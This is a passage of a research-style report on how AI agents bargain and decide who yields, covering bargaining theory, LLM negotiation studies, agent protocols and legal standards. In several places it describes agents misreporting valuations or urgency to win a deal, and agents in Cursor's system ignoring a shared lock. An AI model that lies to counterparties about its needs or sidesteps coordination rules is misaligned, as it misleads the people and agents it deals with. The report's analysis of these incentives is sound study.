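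The agents don't need a common unit of value, because A's figure would still be 0.6 if it doubled all its values. The result depends heavily on what each agent gets without a deal. Suppose B could rent another cluster and gain 5. The two offers would then be worth only 3 and 1 more to B than walking away, so B's figure would rise to 0.67 and A would have to concede first. The rule therefore favours whoever has the better alternative. It also counts only the negotiators' own gains, so it would allow sellers to fix prices at their customers' expense.

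### The last step is a game of Chicken

Suppose there are only two schedules, one worth 8 to A and 4 to B, and the other worth 4 to A and 8 to B. Each agent asks for the one it prefers. Both figures are 0.5, so both agents should concede. Each then offers the schedule the other prefers, and a coin toss decides between them, so each agent gets 6 on average.

But if A expects B to concede, it can get 8 by repeating its offer. B can reason the same way, and if both repeat their offers, they get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recognise this as Chicken and have the agents choose at random whether to concede, as in the Hawk-Dove game. Let *h* be the value of an agent's preferred deal and *l* the value of the other. At equilibrium, each agent concedes with probability 2*l*/(*h* + *l*), which is 2/3 in the example. One negotiation in nine then fails, and the average payoff falls from 6 to about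 5.33.

Endriss describes a simpler one-step protocol that avoids this loss. Each agent makes a single offer, and the offer with the higher product wins. A coin toss settles ties. Neither agent gets another chance to hold out, so the average is 6 again. Assigning the concession by role would also work. Under the rule "if the figures are equal, the buyer concedes", the buyer would get 4 by conceding and nothing by holding out. But this rule would consistently disadvantage a principal that mostly buys, while a coin toss favours neither side.

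### Why would an agent tell the truth?

Ships can see which way another ship is heading, but an agent usually can't see what a deal is worth to the other side. In the cluster example, B could claim that the early schedule is worth only 3 to it. Its figure would then be (8 − 3)/8 = 0.625, just above A's 0.6, and A would have to concede. (An agent can also get its figure wrong without lying, for instance if it slips from the buyer's role into the seller's and uses the wrong principal's values.)

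Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied such lies with two postmen who can swap letters before they set out. In one example, the post office is on a ring road 8 km long. Postman A has letters for two houses, one 1 km from the post office in one direction and the other 3 km away in the other direction. Postman B has a letter for the house on the far side of the ring. Without a swap, each would walk 8 km to make his deliveries and return to the post office.

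If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser walks round the ring with all three letters, so each saves 4 km on average. But suppose A hides the letter for the nearby house. A now seems to need to walk only 6 km, so A can't reasonably agree to go all the way round. B has to go round anyway and passes A's other address, so B takes that letter. A secretly delivers the hidden one, walking 2 km and saving 6 km.

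A lottery with adjustable odds removes the advantage of hiding a letter. Suppose the lottery picks one postman to deliver all the known letters, with the odds set so that both appear to save the same distance. A seems to have less to deliver, so A makes the round trip with probability 3/8. When B makes it instead, A still has to deliver the hidden letter. A therefore walks 4.25 km on average and saves 3.75 km, which is less than A would save by being honest.

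The lottery also discourages invented letters, because the other postman may win the job and ask for a letter that doesn't exist. The proof that no safe lie benefits the liar requires a severe penalty for exposed liars and a way to check that each side does the work it promised. Even then, the proof doesn't cover an invented task that the liar could produce if asked, such as a letter written on the spot. In their 1996 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that these "decoy" lies often benefit the liar in problems, including the postmen's, where doing two sets of tasks together never takes more work than doing them separately.

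Standard theory predicts that the better-informed side in a negotiation will do better, but *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that when only one side was fully informed, that side did worse in all five language models tested. The seller's advantage, measured as its normalised gain minus the buyer's, was between −0.17 and −0.41 when the seller knew more, and between +0.25 and +0.36 when the buyer did. Perhaps the informed agent moves towards a price it knows to be reasonable while the other keeps haggling. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that private information will protect the agent's principal.

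### What is it worth to go first?

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize worth 1. The other player can accept, or refuse and make the next proposal. Suppose each round of delay multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor *d* below 1.

Let *x* be the share that a proposer can get. A player who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now. The first proposer therefore has to offer *dx* and can keep the rest:

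x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

At *d* = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 of the gain and the other player gets 0.474. On a gain of $1,000, proposing first is worth about $53, although the players are otherwise identical. As *d* approaches 1, waiting reduces the value of the gain very little, and the first proposer's advantage approaches zero.

Patience is usually worth more than going first. If the proposer's discount factor is *d*₁ and the other player's is *d*₂, the proposer gets a share of (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). A player with a factor of 0.9 facing one with 0.4 gets 94% by proposing first and 84% by going second. The difference can be even larger if each round costs the players a fixed amount instead, and Rubinstein proved that a first proposer with the lower cost gets the whole prize. People's behaviour fits this at least in direction. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade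 with Private Information* (2026) cites a study of over 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid less.

A small change in procedure can turn the first proposer's advantage into a disadvantage. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players publicly commit to a minimum share before each round. If committing has a small cost that rises with the share claimed, the final split approaches the reverse of the one in Rubinstein's bargaining model as that cost shrinks and the number of possible rounds grows. Whoever writes a negotiation protocol for agents is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, who gets more money.

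### Is it the role or the model?

Proposing first matters much less in negotiations between language models than Rubinstein's formula predicts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents buying and selling supplies, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low, but the seller didn't. When both sides ran the same model, the buyer got 54.1% of the gain if it proposed first and 52.8% if it went second. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes full information, would give a difference of 5 to 9 percentage points at the same discount factors.

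Patience had a much larger effect. Both agents' prompts included each side's discount factor. In the two most lopsided settings, buyers averaged 70.9% when they were the patient side and 40.2% when they were the impatient side. The theoretical shares were about 91% and 13%, so the models divided more equally than theory predicts. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, also found that reasoning about fairness moved agents away from purely selfish play, though their prompt had pointed out the benefits of cooperating.

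Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the division, because it accounts for 90% of the variation that their analysis explains. But the analysis explains only about 15% of all the variation, and it leaves out which company made the model. That matters a great deal, as the buyer's share of the gain shows for each pairing of the three companies' top models:

| | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini 3 Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
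|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller: GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Seller: Gemini 3 Pro** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Seller: Qwen3-Max** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max gets the most of any buyer against every seller, and keeps the least of any seller against every buyer. So calling it a strong or weak negotiator makes little sense without naming its role. When it faces a copy of itself, the seller keeps under 9%, which a difference in ability can't explain. Some of the other gaps are only a few points and may be due to chance.

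Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average as a buyer against other companies' models, at 66.7%, partly because one of its two opponents was Qwen3-Max, the softest seller. But Qwen3-Max did better than Gemini 3 Pro when buying from the same sellers.

Neither role has an advantage everywhere. Liang and Xu's buyers got more than half on average, and an earlier study they cite also found buyers did better than suppliers. But in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), nearly every model got better terms as a seller. Part of the sellers' advantage came from walking away more often. Where a deal was possible, GLM 5.1 agreed every time as a buyer but only 90.2% of the time as a seller, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 99.8% of the time as a buyer and 96.5% as a seller.

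The seller's advantage in *TERMS-Bench* may come from what models have learned about how sellers talk, or from the range of prices available to each side. To test which, a researcher could swap the words "buyer" and "seller" and keep all the numbers the same. If the advantage went to the side now called "seller", it would come from the models' training.

### A stronger model on one side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment that assigned models at random, provides the clearest evidence that the model matters. For a week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in a market. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

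Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, and deals in the copies didn't count. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

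The stronger model did better in both roles, so neither role can explain its advantage. Liang and Xu found the same among models from one company. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, and it held out longer as a seller. Among models from different companies, however, how a model tended to behave in each role could matter more than its general ability, as it did for Qwen3-Max.

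People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Grafen's desperado effect gives a permanent loser a reason to stop yielding, but principals can't act on that reason if they don't notice they are losing.

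Asking an agent to negotiate hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the instruction had no statistically significant effect, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. This is compatible with Liang and Xu's finding about patience, because their prompts changed how much each agent would lose from a delay and gave both agents that information, whereas "negotiate hard" changes only an agent's manner.

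### Taking the first offer

Proposing first matters much more when several sellers compete. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents looked for restaurants and contractors, and businesses' agents replied with offers. Customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In most cases, being first multiplied a business's chances of being chosen by 10 to 30.

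GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, by contrast, the other side could make a counteroffer, and there was no rival to exclude.

A first-come, first-served rule suits two agents that want the same file, but a customer rarely loses much by waiting a few seconds to compare three offers. If customers' agents don't wait, a business gains more from replying faster than from lowering its prices. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then deliver them together. That might work, because the best models showed little preference for whichever business came first in a list of search results, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true of offers.

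### Agents that always settle, and agents that never do

Some models concede even when they should walk away. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject deals that would lose money. The three oldest models still made such deals in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the top models. Most of the bad deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only models that don't reason before answering. Buyers made most of the mistakes, typically by agreeing to pay more than they could expect to earn from the goods. A simple program that calculates the profit before an agent accepts a deal would have prevented these mistakes.

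In negotiations with more parties, agents can have the opposite problem. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided anything they hadn't settled. Without structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended with no agreement. Turning on the models' reasoning didn't change this, although in one setting agents using DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93% of runs but never agreed.

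Holding out may have been partly sensible, since the agents faced no penalty for leaving the decision to the authority. But when each agent kept short notes on the concessions it had made and received, most runs ended in agreement. The same notes had no effect when the researcher supplied them, so showing agents a record of past concessions may not be enough. Ordinary programs that followed textbook concession strategies also reached agreement in most runs. A developer could therefore let such a program decide when to concede and have the language model explain the offer.

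## What duties do current agent protocols and model specifications attach to roles?

In much joint work between agents, one agent assigns a task and another does it. Several published protocols define what the two owe each other. They provide far less guidance for agents of equal standing that want incompatible things, as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent usually do.

### Managers and contractors

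An early example is the Contract Net, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed for networks of computers that solve a problem together. A computer with a task to hand out is the manager, and the one that carries it out is the contractor:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
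2. Idle computers that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, without waiting for the deadline if a bid is good enough.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result.

A computer holds a role only within a particular contract, so it can be a contractor in one and a manager in another. A contractor that splits up its task and announces the parts becomes the manager of the computers that win them.

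After the award, the contractor must do the work, because its bid was binding. The manager must monitor the work and process the results, but it can end the contract and any subcontracts at any time. If the manager skips the bidding and sends a task directly to a particular computer, that computer may refuse and give a reason, because it has not bid for the work.

Smith's protocol also settles one conflict between equals. A computer can have several bids outstanding, so two managers may each award it a contract. It carries out the contracts in the order the awards arrive, so the second manager waits. Smith recognised that an urgent task could get stuck behind a less important one. If the first contract takes 20 minutes, a second contract that takes one minute but is due in five will be late.

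Letting urgent work interrupt other work would prevent this, but Smith had not settled on criteria for when it should. Smith also warns that a single priority number is generally not enough to rank tasks, since that requires all the computers to agree on what is important.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, later issued its own version (FIPA, 2002), in which the manager also tells the losing bidders that they have lost. Smith had left this message out to save traffic. Once the manager accepts a proposal, the contractor is committed to performing the task and must report completion or failure. The standard sets no penalty for failure. The manager may also cancel, in which case the work should end in a way both sides accept. The standard leaves the effects of cancelling half-finished work to whoever builds the system.

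### Clients and remote agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, now addresses similar issues for AI agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the protocol's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and that the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

A2A has two roles. The client asks for work on behalf of a user or another system, and the server, also called the remote agent, does it. The remote agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. When a client sends a request, the remote agent can answer at once or create a task, which moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".

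The remote agent's duties are mostly about reporting. It has to act in line with the capabilities on its card and return a specific error if a client asks for something it can't support. But an A2A agent can accept a task, later decide not to finish it, and report that it has stopped. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page that uses the same names as A2A for task states, defines "rejected" to include cases where an agent decides not to perform a task, whether at the outset or later. In FIPA, by contrast, the contractor commits to the task when the manager accepts its proposal.

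In A2A, the client can ask the remote agent to cancel a task, but the protocol doesn't guarantee that this will work, since the task may already be over or may have reached a stage where the agent can't stop.

Suppose two clients ask a venue's agent for the last free evening in June. A2A's core operations let each client send a request, follow its progress, list its tasks and try to cancel them. None lets a client claim the evening or find out who else wants it, and the list shows only the tasks the client has permission to see. The venue's agent will choose by whatever rule its developer gave it, and the losing client may never learn that rule.

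At least one agent sees both requests in that case. If the clients use two different booking agents, nobody may see both requests until both agents have confirmed the same evening. A2A by design hides each agent's tools, memory and plans from the other. Companies have good reason to keep these private, but a role test needs some evidence both sides can see, such as a shared record of who asked first.

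### Hosts, tools and payments

Agents use a different protocol to reach files, databases and other tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the roles of host, client and server. The host is the application that runs the AI model. It creates a separate client for each server, obtains the user's consent, and controls permissions and anything that passes between servers. A server provides tools or data. It must respect the host's security limits and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

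Within one application, the host can settle a conflict, for instance by letting one edit finish before it allows another. But two coding agents running in different applications have different hosts, and the architecture defines no role with authority over both. The agents may edit the same file through a shared server. Each request is self-contained, so the server's developer would have to add a record of which agent claimed the file and a check that refuses the second edit.

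Payment protocols add duties about money. The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives separate roles to the user, the shopping agent, the merchant, the company that holds the user's payment details and the merchant's payment processor, as well as the card network and the issuing bank. When the user is present, the merchant signs the shopping cart's contents, which commits it to deliver at that price, and then the user signs them too. When the user is away, the shopping agent works from limits the user signed beforehand, such as two concert tickets for at most $200.

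These signatures make it fairly clear who broke a promise. But two shopping agents trying to buy the last pair of tickets have no roles towards each other. The merchant chooses between them by signing only one of their carts, which may favour the faster agent.

*Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) proposes requirements for later protocols. An agent could pause a delegated task and ask the orchestrator for permission to continue. The orchestrator could approve, refuse or approve with changes. If it didn't answer in time, the agent would halt that part of the work. An agent that passes a task on could not grant more authority than it had received.

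The document also calls for a way to mark some tasks as more urgent than others. Such marks could help decide which agent yields, but they run into the problem Smith saw with priority numbers, and an agent that gains by going first has a reason to mark everything urgent. The document has no requirement for settling a conflict between equals. Its "peer agent" is one that receives a subtask from another agent, so it is closer to a contractor than to an equal. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

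### A draft about conflict between agents

Another Internet-Draft, *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with conflict between AI agents that run telephone and data networks. The first version is dated 10 June 2026 and expires on 12 December. It is an individual submission, for information only, so it is not a standard and the IETF has not endorsed it.

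Janz and colleagues argue that agents come into conflict by acting, not by reasoning. An agent that only monitors a network can cause a clash only through the agents it informs. They distinguish five kinds of conflict:

| Kind of conflict | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One agent wants a cell's data rate below 5 Mbps and another wants it above 8 Mbps | Refuse a request, return it to its owner or apply a priority rule |
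| Soft contradiction | One agent sets a minimum bandwidth and another sets a maximum cost | Negotiate, set prices or weigh the two goals |
| Ordering | Two agents change the same device, and the result depends on who goes first | Make them take turns, in an order set by priority or policy |
| Impact | One agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage, and a power-saving feature undoes the improvement | Test the actions in a simulation, or check the effects afterwards |
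| Agent against fixed rule | An agent's plan conflicts with a setting that an engineer entered by hand | Treat the setting as a goal in its own right, or decide which takes precedence |

A yielding rule works best for hard contradictions and ordering conflicts. In a soft contradiction, both sides may get part of what they want, as in a price negotiation.

Impact conflicts are harder because the agents may not detect that they are interfering with each other. In one of the draft's examples, an operator raises the capacity of a network slice, a share of the network set aside for one service. The software that manages the radio takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, while admission control is already letting in more users. The software that manages the transport network needs seconds or minutes to adjust, and in the meantime the neighbouring slice becomes too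 slow.

Each program did its own job correctly, and no single request looked wrong. A "first to arrive goes ahead" rule would not have helped, because the programs had no signal that they were in an encounter.

Janz and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection. Fixed rules first limit what any agent may propose. A mechanism suited to the type of conflict then chooses among the remaining options. A simulation tests the choice before it takes effect. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to its last working configuration and calls a human operator. They consider priority rules dependable and transparent, but expect them to work poorly when many agents have conflicting preferences.

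They also criticise another draft, which proposes an AI agent for managing networks. The draft defines an interface through which such agents interact, but barely covers what happens when two of them conflict. In their view, an architecture like this "has left the interesting work undone". The same criticism applies to A2A.

Their main remedy is to avoid equal standing where possible by putting each agent inside a management domain, a part of the network with its own authority, which can settle disputes among the agents there. They consider it hardest to coordinate an agent and a domain that can both change the same equipment independently. Agents in different domains would still have to negotiate.

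The draft supports these claims with examples and existing standards, but reports no experiments. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted the draft's preferred arrangement, and the draft's authors have contributed to ETSI's work on agent coordination. The list of conflicts is useful even if that arrangement is not the best one.

### Whose instructions should a model follow?

After a protocol delivers a message, the receiving model must decide how much weight to give it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should do this.

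The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Another AI agent can be an operator or a user, depending on its role in the conversation. If an agent has neither role, Claude should treat its instructions as information rather than orders. For example, if a rival agent says it claimed a file first, Claude should treat the message as evidence to check.

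OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system, developer and user instructions. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction that has authority grants it to them. Another agent's request therefore counts as an instruction if it reaches the model as a user message, but only as information if it arrives as tool output. A developer who connects two agents can decide, perhaps without intending to, whether one must obey the other.

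Both approaches give an orchestrator authority over its subagents. Under Anthropic's constitution, when Claude directs other agents, it relates to them as an operator or user relates to Claude. A subagent is not its orchestrator's principal, so the orchestrator assesses the subagent's output as information. The constitution also prevents authority from growing as it passes down a chain. If an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given. OpenAI's ranking creates much the same relationship between orchestrator and subagent when the subagent receives its task as a user message and returns its answer as a tool output.

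An agent that is neither principal nor subordinate has a weaker claim on other agents. Anthropic wants Claude to treat the agents it works with as colleagues by default, briefing them properly, being courteous and assuming reasonable good faith. Claude should also voice disagreement, stay wary and refuse to join in wrongdoing, even if the other agents are copies of itself. Under OpenAI's ranking of whom a model obeys, an outside agent has no authority to make the model wait.

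Good faith can prevent some conflicts, but it doesn't determine which agent should yield. Two users may want the same program in different languages, as in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting orders, while each has authority over only one copy of Claude. Both copies can then follow their instructions exactly, treat each other politely and still end up with incompatible plans.

Neither ranking of authority breaks this tie, but both allow a rule that does. An operator or developer could tell its agent to accept the repository's record of claims as final. The record's authority would then come from a principal, so the agent would not have to trust the rival that benefits from the record. This works only if the other agent's operator or developer gives the same instruction.

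A written distinction between an orchestrator and an unfamiliar agent also helps only to the extent that the model understands it, and training as a subagent may teach a model to defer to other agents in general.

### Does giving agents roles change what they do?

Anthropic's game-building experiment partly tested whether a title alone has an effect. Telling agents which kinds of team to form, or appointing a chief executive, made little difference compared with a basic prompt to form teams and work together.

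Anthropic judged the games bad under all three prompts. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. But Anthropic's charts combine the results for all three prompts, so they don't show whether either set of roles helped a little.

The choice of model made a much larger difference. Two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged few of their pull requests, and the share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 to 80.

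Assigning jobs to agents doesn't determine whose change is applied first when two finished jobs conflict. Similarly, DivvyBench's Leader and Follower labels were of little use without a rule for dividing the targets.

In another Anthropic experiment, the company gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Without being assigned different roles, the agents came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools. They could talk on a forum and review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether a flaw was new and real.

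A group of agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code. But the group used about four times as much computation, and roughly half of its flaws were outside the directories the separate agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation.

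Finding flaws is also easier to share than building a game, because one agent's failure doesn't ruin another's work. The one assigned role, the arbiter's, came with the power to settle a specific question, while the chief executive's role came with no such power over conflicting changes.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had more success with roles. It first gave all its agents equal status, according to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

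This worked badly. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely. The system rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents became cautious. They made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which no agent was responsible for.

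Cursor's next design separated planners from workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. A worker takes a task, finishes it and submits the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Cursor reports that this solved most of its coordination problems and let it run much larger projects.

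These roles gave the agents different duties. A worker had one task to finish and could ignore the rest of the project, while the planners had to make sure that somebody got the difficult parts. Paliskara and colleagues' Claude teams likewise did better with a lead agent that had no tasks of its own. But Cursor was describing its own engineering work, not a controlled experiment, and it changed several things at once, so Cursor's improvement may not have come from the roles alone.

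Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent responsible for checking quality and resolving conflicts between workers. It dropped the role because the integrator delayed everyone and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Conflicts are easier to resolve in code than in most settings because a worker can revise a conflicting change and try again, which an agent can't do after losing the last pair of concert tickets.

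Cursor could appoint planners because it controlled every agent in the project. When two companies' agents interact in a shared repository or marketplace, each company may have its own planner, and neither planner has authority over the other.

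## By what standard should the duty to yield be assigned?

When no planner has authority over both agents, they need a rule for which one yields, and someone has to choose what to base it on. A rule based on almost any visible difference between the agents will prevent collisions, so preventing them can't be the only standard for choosing. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) says that if the law doesn't decide whose interest prevails, "might makes right" and the stronger or shrewder side wins. Among AI agents, the winner would often be the faster or more stubborn one.

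Three tests help compare the possible standards. Both sides should be able to observe the difference between them that the rule relies on, or they will misread their roles. The difference should be hard to fake. People should also be willing to accept the rule before they know which role they will have.

Suppose a dentist has one appointment left this week. Ana's assistant asks for it at 9:00, for a routine check-up. Ben's assistant asks for it at 9:05, because Ben has a bad toothache. The booking system hasn't confirmed either request. Getting the appointment this week instead of next is worth $20 to Ana and $100 to Ben.

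| Standard | Who gets the appointment | Can both sides see it? | Is it hard to fake? | Would people accept it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to ask goes ahead | Ana | Yes, if the booking system records requests | Yes | Probably, if all assistants are about equally fast |
| Whoever can wait more cheaply yields | Ben | No | No | Yes, if the estimates are right |
| Whoever can do more harm yields | No answer | Often | Often | Yes, where a collision could injure someone |
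| The more urgent need goes ahead | Ben | No | No | Yes, if claims are honest |
| The more capable assistant yields | Depends on the assistants | Rarely | No | Doubtful |
| Drawing lots | Either, with even odds | Yes, if the booking system draws | Yes, with one entry per patient | Yes, though it ignores need |
| Taking turns | Whoever yielded last time | Yes, with a shared record | Partly | Yes, if people compete often |

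Order of arrival is the easiest standard to apply, but it gives Ana the appointment even though she loses far less by waiting. It also rewards people for asking before they need anything. If booking is free, an assistant has a reason to reserve an appointment every month in case its user gets a toothache.

A random draw also ignores the toothache. Taking turns works best when the same people compete repeatedly, and Ana and Ben may never compete again. The dentist could instead give a credit to every patient who yields, which they could use against anyone later, but then patients could collect credits by asking for appointments they hoped to lose.

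Capability is a poor standard, whether the duty falls on the more capable agent or the less capable one. A more capable assistant may find another dentist more easily, which is a reason for it to yield. But an agent can't easily check which model another agent runs, and a capable one could pretend to be weak. People would also have less reason to pay for a good assistant if it had to yield more often. If the weaker assistant yielded instead, people who couldn't afford a better one would keep losing.

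### Who can give way most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this standard for accidents in a 1970 book. Posner (2005) explains in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that the aim is to minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. The law should therefore hold responsible the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, known as the "cheapest cost avoider".

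This suits yielding well because only one side needs to give way. The loss is $20 if Ana waits and $100 if Ben does, so Ana should wait. The ranking of ships by ability to manoeuvre follows similar logic, but it works because a crew can usually see what kind of vessel it is meeting, whereas Ana's assistant can't see that Ben has a toothache.

People's behaviour can sometimes show how much something matters to them more reliably than what they say. Posner describes how economists estimate the value people place on their lives from the pay they demand for dangerous work. If people want $500 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $5 million. A booking system could similarly use what patients have paid in the past to be seen sooner. Those payments would show how much people with toothaches value being seen sooner on average, but not whether Ben has a toothache.

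When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the side that can most easily correct a mistaken assignment by making a deal. In the example, this favours arrival order as a starting point. Ben's assistant finds that someone has already asked for the appointment, so it can make an offer, while Ana's assistant may not know that anyone else is interested.

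Posner admires Calabresi's framework but criticises him for condemning the existing law of negligence as irrational without studying how it worked in practice, and for discussing many alternatives without settling on one. Later research supported the view that negligence law reduces accidents. Similarly, a rule that compares what each agent would lose by yielding may seem better in theory than "first come, first served" but work worse once agents start to misreport those losses.

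### Who can do the most harm?

*The Highway Code*, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, places the greatest responsibility on people in charge of vehicles that can cause the greatest harm. A driver couldn't work out from this principle alone when to stop, so the code adds specific duties. A driver turning at a junction should give way to pedestrians who are crossing or waiting to cross the side road, and shouldn't cut across a cyclist who is going straight ahead. Cyclists should give way to pedestrians on shared cycle tracks. Pedestrians are still responsible for their own safety and other people's.

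The duties also differ in legal force. A driver who fails to give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing commits an offence. The duty to let waiting pedestrians cross at a junction is only advice, but a court can consider a breach when deciding who is liable.

People have good reason to accept this standard before they know whether they will be walking or driving, because a pedestrian risks serious injury, while a driver who yields loses a few seconds. But the standard can't determine whether Ana's or Ben's assistant should yield, since neither can injure anyone by asking for an appointment. It would be more useful for agents with unequal powers. For instance, a coding agent with permission to delete other agents' work could have a duty to wait for one that can edit only its own, and both could check the permissions in the repository's records.

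A rule that the stronger agent should yield would need enforcement, because self-interest can lead that agent to yield less. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) use a game in which a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choose whether to slow down as they approach each other. When the players are unequal, the stronger one yields less often than it would against an equal, while the weaker one does not change its behavior. The stronger one therefore goes first more often.

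### Why urgency invites false claims

Urgency is the most attractive standard as long as everyone is honest. Suppose that two patients compete for each appointment, and that each has a 10% chance of needing it urgently. An appointment is worth $100 to an urgent patient and $20 to any other. Under arrival order or a draw, need has no effect on who wins, so the average value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = $28

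If urgent patients go first and a coin toss settles ties, an urgent patient gets the appointment whenever there is at least one, which happens 19% of the time. The average value rises to

0.19 × 100 + 0.81 × 20 = $35.20

A person who didn't yet know their own needs would therefore choose the urgency rule.

But anyone can claim to be urgent. Claiming urgency raises a patient's chance of winning from one half to certainty if the other patient doesn't claim it, and from zero to one half if the other patient does. Either way, a false claim for a $20 check-up is worth $10. Once everybody claims urgency, the coin decides every case and the average falls back to $28. An assistant may not even need to lie outright, because it could describe a slight ache as severe pain.

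Later audits can restore honesty if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the dentist checks a random share of urgent claims and fines patients whose claims were false. Lying stops being worthwhile when the share multiplied by the fine exceeds $10. If the dentist checks 5% of claims, the fine has to exceed $200. Honest claims average 0.2 per appointment, so the dentist would make about one check per hundred appointments. The urgency rule adds $7.20 of value per appointment, so the checks are worth making unless each costs more than $720.

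Audits have weaknesses that this calculation leaves out. A dentist can examine a tooth, but it is much harder to check whether a company needed a file at once. A fine also deters only people who expect to pay it, and an assistant that opens a new account for each request could avoid it. Another possibility is to give each person a fixed number of urgent claims per year. This discourages false claims even if nobody checks them, because each one leaves one fewer for a real emergency. But someone who has many real emergencies in a year may run out.

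### What if the latecomer can pay?

Payment makes people back up their claims. Suppose that arrival order gives Ana the appointment. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish three ways in which the law could protect her right to it:

- **Property rule.** Ben has to buy the appointment from Ana at a price she accepts. Any price between $20 and $100 leaves them both better off.
- **Liability rule.** Ben can take the appointment without Ana's consent if he pays a price that somebody else has set, say $40.
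- **Inalienability.** Ana can't transfer the appointment, even if she and Ben both want her to.

A patient who values a check-up at $20 has no reason to pay $40 to displace someone, so the dentist doesn't have to check patients' claims. But if Ana also had a toothache, a liability rule would let Ben take an appointment worth $100 to her for $40. A property rule would let her refuse, but it would also let her hold out for $95 even if she only wanted a check-up, and the two assistants might still be haggling when the appointment began.

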